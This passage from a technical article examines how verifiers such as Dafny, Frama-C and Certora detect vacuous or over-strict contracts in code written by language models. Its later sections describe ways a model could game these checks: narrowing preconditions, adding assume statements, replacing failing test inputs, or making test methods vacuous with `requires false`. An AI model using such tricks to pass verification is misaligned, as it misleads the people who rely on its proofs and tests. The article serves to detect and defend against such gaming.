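Tomb and Joshi have not seen this cause trouble in practice, but they did not measure how close the cores are to minimal. Their experience also comes from code that nobody had optimised to avoid the warning. If training rewarded a model for verified code without warnings, contradictions missed in this way would be among those that survived. A verifier can shrink a core by removing statements and running the solver again, but this takes more solver time.

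Minimal cores do not remove every gap. Consider a Dafny method on natural numbers:

```
method Gaps(a: nat, b: nat) returns (d: nat, e: nat)
  requires a < b
  requires b < a
{
  d := b - a;
  e := a - b;
}
```

Dafny must prove that neither result is negative. The clause `a < b` and the negated goal for `d` form a minimal core, as do the clause `b < a` and the negated goal for `e`. If Dafny sends the two goals to the solver separately, both clauses and both goals can count as used, and neither option produces a warning. In a single query, a minimal core would contain only the two clauses, which would reveal the contradiction. According to Dafny's manual, Dafny normally sends all of a method's goals together, but it may split them if the solver times out and always splits them if the programmer asks.

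### Why the proof's favourite restrictions pass

A contradiction warning cannot detect a precondition that is merely too strict. If one input satisfies all the assumptions and reaches the goal, the assumptions are consistent and every core must include the goal. The table shows how both warnings apply to versions of `average`, with minimal cores and one query per function. "Clumsy" is the formula that can overflow and "correct" is the one that cannot.

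| Condition added | Formula | Pairs the contract admits | Contradictory-assumption warning | Redundant-assumption warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `a < b` and `b < a` | clumsy | 0 | yes | no |
| `a < b` and `b < a` | correct | 0 | if the core contains the clauses | if the core contains the goals |
| `a + b <= 255` | correct | 32,896 | no | yes |
| `a + b <= 255` | clumsy | 32,896 | no | no |
| `a == 7` and `b == 9` | clumsy | 1 | no | no |
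| `assume(a + b <= 255)` in the body | clumsy | 65,536 | no | no |

The preconditions `a == 7` and `b == 9` allow only one of 65,536 input pairs, but they still cause no warning. Neither is redundant, because the overflow check needs a limit on both inputs. The assumption in the body also causes no warning because, like the narrowed precondition, it is consistent and the proof depends on it.

The redundant-assumption warning is most useful for catching careless restrictions. One of Re:Form's models wrote a `Divide100` contract that requires x to divide 100 without remainder. That condition isn't needed to prove `y == 100 / x`, so a fine-grained core would leave it out. The model put the condition in the same clause as `x != 0`, but Boogie can track the two halves of an "and" separately.

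The Java method `changeCase`, whose precondition excluded digits and most punctuation, is less straightforward. Suppose a Dafny version had a branch for characters below `A` with its own return statement. The precondition contradicts that branch condition, so the solver could prove the postcondition there vacuously, and Dafny would warn about contradictory assumptions. The solver could instead prove it from the fact that the postcondition concerns only lower-case letters, none of which comes before `A`. That proof uses the goal and ignores the precondition. If the solver also ignored the precondition everywhere else, Dafny would report it as redundant. The same fault can lead to different warnings, depending on which core the solver returns.

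A redundant precondition is not necessarily too strict. For example, `n >= 0` excludes nothing when `n` is a natural number. In Dafny's binary search, the proof doesn't need the precondition that the array is sorted, but only because the contract never requires the method to find the value. Deleting the precondition would silence the warning, but adding the missing postcondition would be the better repair. Tomb and Joshi also describe assertions that serve only to introduce an expression that makes the solver apply the right general fact. A core can omit such an assertion even though the proof fails without it, so a tool that deletes redundant statements has to rerun the verifier afterwards.

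When a model adds a precondition because its proof fails without it, the successful proof uses that precondition, so the redundant-assumption warning does not appear. This happens with `a + b <= 255` on the clumsy `average`, where the core contains both the clause and the goal. The core also contains both for a function that returns the sum of two bytes, where the same clause is justified.

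## Reachability checks and test calls that need a valid input

An unsatisfiable core reveals a vacuous proof only if the solver leaves the goal out of the core. A reachability check ignores the goal and searches for an input that satisfies all the assumptions and leads execution to a chosen point in the program. Such an input shows that the assumptions do not contradict each other.

### Taking the assertions out

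The Certora Prover verifies smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. Its users write rules that state assumptions with `require`, call the contract's functions and make assertions about the results. Certora's *Rule Sanity Checks* includes a rule that passes whatever the function `f` does:

```
rule vacuous {
    uint x;
    require x > 2;
    require x < 1;
    assert f(x) == 2;
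}
```

The Prover's vacuity check ignores the assertion and tests whether any execution can reach the end of the rule. No execution can, because no number is both above 2 and below 1, so the Prover marks the rule with a yellow icon.

The Certora Prover has a version of this check for programs on the Solana blockchain. According to Certora's *Rule Sanity Checks (Solana)*, the Prover deletes every assertion and adds `cvlr_satisfy!(true)` at the end, which succeeds if at least one execution reaches it. The document's example requires an amount to be at least 2 and at most 1, so no execution reaches the added line and the check fails.

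A normal proof establishes P ⟹ wp(S, Q). If S′ is the code without its assertions, the vacuity check fails when the verifier can prove

P ⟹ wp(S′, false)

No final state satisfies `false`, so wp(S′, false) holds only for inputs that an assumption inside the code rules out. If such assumptions rule out every input that P admits, or if P admits none, no execution reaches the end of the code. The formula contains no goals, so the check also detects the contradiction in the Dafny method `Gaps`, which an unsatisfiable core can fail to reveal.

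The contradiction can also come from the functions a rule calls rather than from its `require` statements. In another of Certora's examples, a rule deposits some currency, transfers it to a recipient whose balance is zero, and asserts that the balance is now positive. Both calls use the same transaction data, but `deposit` cancels itself if the call carries no currency and `transfer` cancels itself if the call carries any, so no execution completes both.

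The vacuity check is off unless the user passes `--rule_sanity`. It also misses a contradiction inside an assertion, such as "if x < 0, then x >= 5" for an unsigned x. Execution reaches that assertion, but the "if" part is never true. An advanced mode has a separate check for this, which would be useful with machine-written contracts because a model can move a restriction from the precondition into an "if" in the postcondition.

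### A false assertion that ought to fail

Smoke testing, the older technique that Tomb and Joshi tried on Dafny code, gets the same information from an unmodified verifier. It inserts `assert false` at a point in the program, and if the verifier can prove that assertion, no execution can reach that point. Boogie, the intermediate language behind Dafny, has a `/smoke` option for this, which by default gives the solver ten seconds per attempt (Debian's *boogie(1)*).

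*No Smoke without Fire* (Blanchard, Correnson and colleagues, 2024) describes a reachability check for the C verifier Frama-C. Its example is a function that returns its argument x, with the preconditions x < 0 and x > 0 and the postcondition that the result is 42. Frama-C proves all three of the function's goals. With smoke tests switched on, it also proves `false` at the start of the function and reports a failed smoke test.

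Frama-C places smoke tests at the start of functions and loops, after calls and in branches. It skips most points that are reachable exactly when an earlier point is. The tests in branches can expose some preconditions that are too strict without being contradictory. In the Java method `changeCase`, a check at the end would pass because letters reach it, but a smoke test in the branch for characters below `A` would fail. A smoke test would also fail in the branch of SpecRL's `Max` that handles empty arrays, which the precondition excludes. The clumsy `average` has no branches, so smoke tests would not expose its precondition `a + b <= 255`, which leaves all of the code reachable.

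An unreachable branch can also be deliberate. Blanchard and colleagues give the example of a division function that requires a positive divisor but, as a precaution, still returns 0 if the divisor is 0. The programmer can write `assert \false` in that branch to mark it as deliberately unreachable, and Frama-C then proves the assertion and gives no warning. If a model adds such an assertion, an audit should reject it, as with Dafny's `{:contradiction}`.

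The largest published trial took place at Thales, a technology company that verified a JavaCard virtual machine, the software that runs programs on smart cards. The virtual machine has over 7,000 lines of C, with more than 30,000 lines of specification. Frama-C generated 2,350 smoke tests, which added about 20 minutes to a proof run of over four hours. Only 37 failed, and Blanchard and colleagues call all of them false alarms, because the assumptions made for that version explain why the code is unreachable. None of the 363 tests of preconditions failed. However, engineers had run smoke tests throughout the project and had the chance to repair earlier contradictions, so the result gives little indication of what the tests would find in a model's first draft.

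Java verifiers have long had similar checks. Janota, Grigore and Moskal (2007), in *Reachability Analysis for Annotated Code*, built one for ESC/Java2, the successor to the verifier that Houdini used. OpenJML, the verifier in the Java study, can check whether any input satisfies a precondition, whether each branch is reachable and whether the method can finish, but these checks are off by default.

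A reachability check can miss a contradiction that arises later in the method. In one of OpenJML's examples, a method requires i < 0 and its body then assumes i > 0. The precondition can be satisfied by itself, so a check at the start would pass, and only a check after the assumption finds the contradiction.

### Turning each failure into a test

When the proof of a false assertion fails, the solver can often supply an input that reaches the assertion. In *Seeding Contradiction*, Huang, Meyer and Oriol (2023) insert `check False`, the Eiffel form of `assert false`, into every branch of a program and collect the resulting inputs into a test suite. In their first example, a routine sets x to 1 if a is positive and to 2 otherwise. The two inserted assertions fail for a = 1 and a = 0, which gives one test for each branch.

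This simple version fails if another conditional follows. A verifier assumes an assertion after checking it, even if the check failed. If both branches of the first conditional contain `check False`, the verifier therefore treats all later code as unreachable and produces no tests for it. Huang and colleagues solve this by numbering the branches and adding a variable `bn` that can take any of the numbers. The assertion in branch 3 becomes "if bn = 3, check False", so it blocks execution only when `bn` is 3. Frama-C avoids the problem with a kind of assertion that it checks but never assumes.

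On 20 small Eiffel programs, the technique covered every branch that any input can reach, in about half a second per program. *A Toolkit for Automated Testing of Dafny*, by Fedchin, Dean and colleagues, introduced DTest, a related tool for Dafny. DTest compiles the generated tests and checks the tested method's postcondition when they run.

Tests generated this way cannot show that a precondition is too strict, because the solver only picks inputs that the precondition allows. For the narrowed `average`, every generated pair would sum to at most 255 and the function would return the right answer each time, so a reviewer would see full coverage and no failures.

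### Witness, contradiction or unknown

A solver can give three answers, and their meaning depends on what the verifier is trying to establish:

| Solver's answer | In a proof | In a reachability check |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfiable, with values | The values are a counterexample | The values are a witness |
| Unsatisfiable | The goal holds | Nothing reaches the point |
| Unknown | The goal remains unproved | The question remains open |

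In a proof, a verifier can safely treat "unknown" as a failure, because the only risk is rejecting a correct program. A reachability check has no equally safe choice. Frama-C counts an undecided smoke test as passed, so it can miss a contradiction. The opposite policy, requiring a witness, would reject good specifications whenever the solver could not find one. In the JavaCard project, six of the 37 failures needed the SMT solver, which found all six with two seconds per test but only one with one second. It found no more with limits of up to ten seconds.

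Solvers often return "unknown" because of quantifiers ("for all" and "there exists"). According to Microsoft's guide to Z3, the solver can decide formulas without quantifiers, but no procedure can decide every formula that contains them. A precondition that an array is sorted, for example, is a statement about all pairs of positions. Z3 mainly handles quantifiers by substituting terms that already occur in the query, such as position 0 or position k + 1. If some of the resulting statements contradict each other, the whole formula is unsatisfiable and the solver can stop. If they do not, infinitely many cases may remain untried, so the solver usually cannot confirm that a witness exists.

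A contract without quantifiers can have the same problem, because the verifier adds quantifiers of its own. Bugariu, Ter-Gabrielyan and Müller note in *Identifying Overly Restrictive Matching Patterns in SMT-based Program Verifiers (Extended Version)* that verifiers often use quantifiers to define functions and describe arrays.

The solver's task is much easier if someone else supplies the witness. To show that the array [1, 4, 4, 6] satisfies the precondition, the verifier only has to prove that these four numbers are in order. This is an ordinary proof, in which the solver looks for a contradiction.

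A witness doesn't show how many valid inputs the precondition excludes. OpenJML's documentation warns about this with the assumptions `i <= 0` and `i >= 0`. The check passes because 0 satisfies both, but if `i` is a Java `int`, they exclude the other 4,294,967,295 values. Likewise, the inputs 0 and 0 are a witness for `average` with no precondition, with `a + b <= 255`, and with a precondition that admits only those inputs. To tell these cases apart, someone has to try other inputs that the method should handle.

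### Test calls in 110 Dafny programs

In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs and Test Oracles*, Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026) supplied valid inputs through ordinary test calls. They removed the contracts, loop invariants and other proof annotations from 110 Dafny programs, then had language models write new ones from each program's code, English description and tests.

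Dafny checks these tests without running them. At each call it has to prove that the arguments satisfy the precondition. It then has to prove the test's assertion about the result from the postcondition, without looking at the method's body. For an input x₁ and acceptable outputs y₁ to yₚ, a contract passes if

P(x₁) ∧ (for all y: Q(x₁, y) ⟹ (y = y₁ or … or y = yₚ))

The precondition is joined to the rest of the condition by "and", so a test fails if the precondition excludes its input, however good the postcondition is. The tests also call each method, which nothing did in the Java benchmarks.

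One of the programs is a binary search that returns the position of a number in an array, or −1 if the number is not there. Its tests search [1, 4, 4, 6] for 1, 3 and 4. The table shows how some possible preconditions would fare. The check in the middle column is at the start of the method.

| Precondition | Reachability check | Test calls |
|---|---|---|
| The array is sorted | passes | pass |
| Each element is greater than the one before | passes | fail |
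| The array is sorted and has exactly four elements | passes | pass |
| The array's length is negative | fails | fail |

The test calls catch the second precondition because the array contains 4 twice. They miss the third because they all use the same four-element array.

### What the models wrote

The best results came from running Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 side by side and keeping the better output each time. When an attempt failed, the models received Dafny's error messages and tried again. They solved 98.2% of the programs (108 of 110) within eight attempts and needed two on average. Without error messages, the same pair solved 57.3% in up to five independent attempts.

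Faria and colleagues then compared all 110 contracts with ones written by experts. They judged 106 logically equivalent. Three had a precondition that was too weak, and one had a postcondition that was too strong. None had a precondition that was too strict, unlike some of the contracts the Java agents wrote.

The tests may not be the only reason for these results, because the Dafny models also had a description of each method, and Faria and colleagues report no run without tests. They examined 165 failed attempts by Claude Opus 4.5 and found seven in which the method verified but its tests did not. In all seven, the cause was a weak or missing postcondition, so there is no direct evidence that the test calls stopped an over-restrictive precondition.

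A clean-up step probably contributed as well. After a program verified, a tool deleted generated lines, including `requires` clauses, one piece at a time and kept each deletion if the program still verified without taking longer. The comparison with the experts' contracts came after this step. The tool would have removed any precondition that neither the code nor the tests needed, such as the character range in `changeCase`, but not `a + b <= 255` on the clumsy `average`.

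The same step may explain why the remaining faulty preconditions were all too permissive. In one of the three cases, the description of the method `MaxDistEqual` requires a non-empty array, but the generated contract does not. The code handles an empty array safely, so the tool could have deleted this condition if the model wrote it.

### Tests that ought to fail

Faria and colleagues caught these errors with a second kind of test. A line marked `//@invalid` contains a call or an assertion that should fail verification, such as a binary search in the unsorted array [2, 1]. After a program passes its normal tests, their tool activates these lines one at a time and runs Dafny again. If Dafny accepts one, the model gets an error message and another attempt. Claude Opus 4.5 then produced correct versions of all four faulty contracts.

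Tests that expect invalid calls to be rejected need to be run alongside tests with valid inputs, because a contradictory precondition rejects every call and so passes all the invalid-call tests. A rejected call also doesn't prove that the precondition excludes the input, since Dafny also rejects a call when the solver can't prove a precondition that holds. Spec-Harness fixes the input in a stub and avoids this ambiguity by requiring a proof of either the precondition or its negation.

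The normal tests have the reverse problem, since a good contract can fail one when the verifier lacks a hint. In the binary search example, Dafny needs the extra assertion `a[0] == 1` to prove the result of the test that searches for 1. More than half of the 110 programs needed such hints, which were especially common in the tests.

### How many exclusions the tests can find

A test call can detect an exclusion only if it uses an excluded input. If a precondition excludes a share f of the valid inputs, the chance that n randomly chosen valid inputs all miss the fault is

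(1 − f)ⁿ

The precondition `a + b <= 255` excludes about half of all pairs, so five random pairs would miss the excluded inputs about 3% of the time. If a precondition excluded only one valid input in a hundred, five random tests would miss the excluded inputs 95% of the time.

People rarely choose test inputs at random. They like small numbers, and any two numbers up to 127 have a sum that fits in a byte, so a long list of such tests could miss the fault in `average`. But people also often test special cases, such as the empty array, that random selection might never produce. A useful suite for judging preconditions would include the largest and smallest allowed values, repeated elements, empty collections, and at least one input for each branch of the code.

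Static tests also miss an assumption statement in the body, such as `assume(a + b <= 255)` in `average`, because the verifier checks the tests against the contract alone. Someone therefore has to either run the tests as well or ban assumption statements, as the prompt in the Dafny study does.

### When the model also writes the tests

In the Dafny study, the tests came with the dataset, and the repair prompt included an instruction not to remove them. If a model controlled the tests and narrowed the precondition of `average`, a call with 200 and 100 would fail. The quickest repair would be to replace those numbers with 20 and 10. Every test would then pass, and the suite would look like evidence for the overly narrow contract.

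This can happen without any attempt to cheat. A model that treats `changeCase` as only for letters will probably test it only on letters, so the tests agree with the precondition because both contain the same misunderstanding. Tests that a tool derives from the contract have a similar weakness. Huang, Meyer and Oriol (2026), in *Combining Tests and Proofs for Better Software Verification*, warn that a language model's specification may make the code provable and still be wrong, which can prevent their tool from generating some relevant tests.

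A model could also make the tests vacuous. If a test method has the precondition `requires false`, Dafny proves every call and assertion inside it, and no error appears elsewhere because nothing calls a test method. Putting a call inside a branch that never runs has the same effect. The prompt in the Dafny study forbids preconditions on test methods, but a model may not follow it. Faria and colleagues recommend that people inspect the generated solutions. A training pipeline could compare the tests with the originals, as Ma and colleagues' audit does for contracts, and add a smoke test at the end of each test method.

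If there are no original tests, another person or program can use the task description to choose inputs without seeing the model's precondition. Some of these inputs should stay hidden from the model, because otherwise it could write a precondition that admits the examples it has seen and little else.
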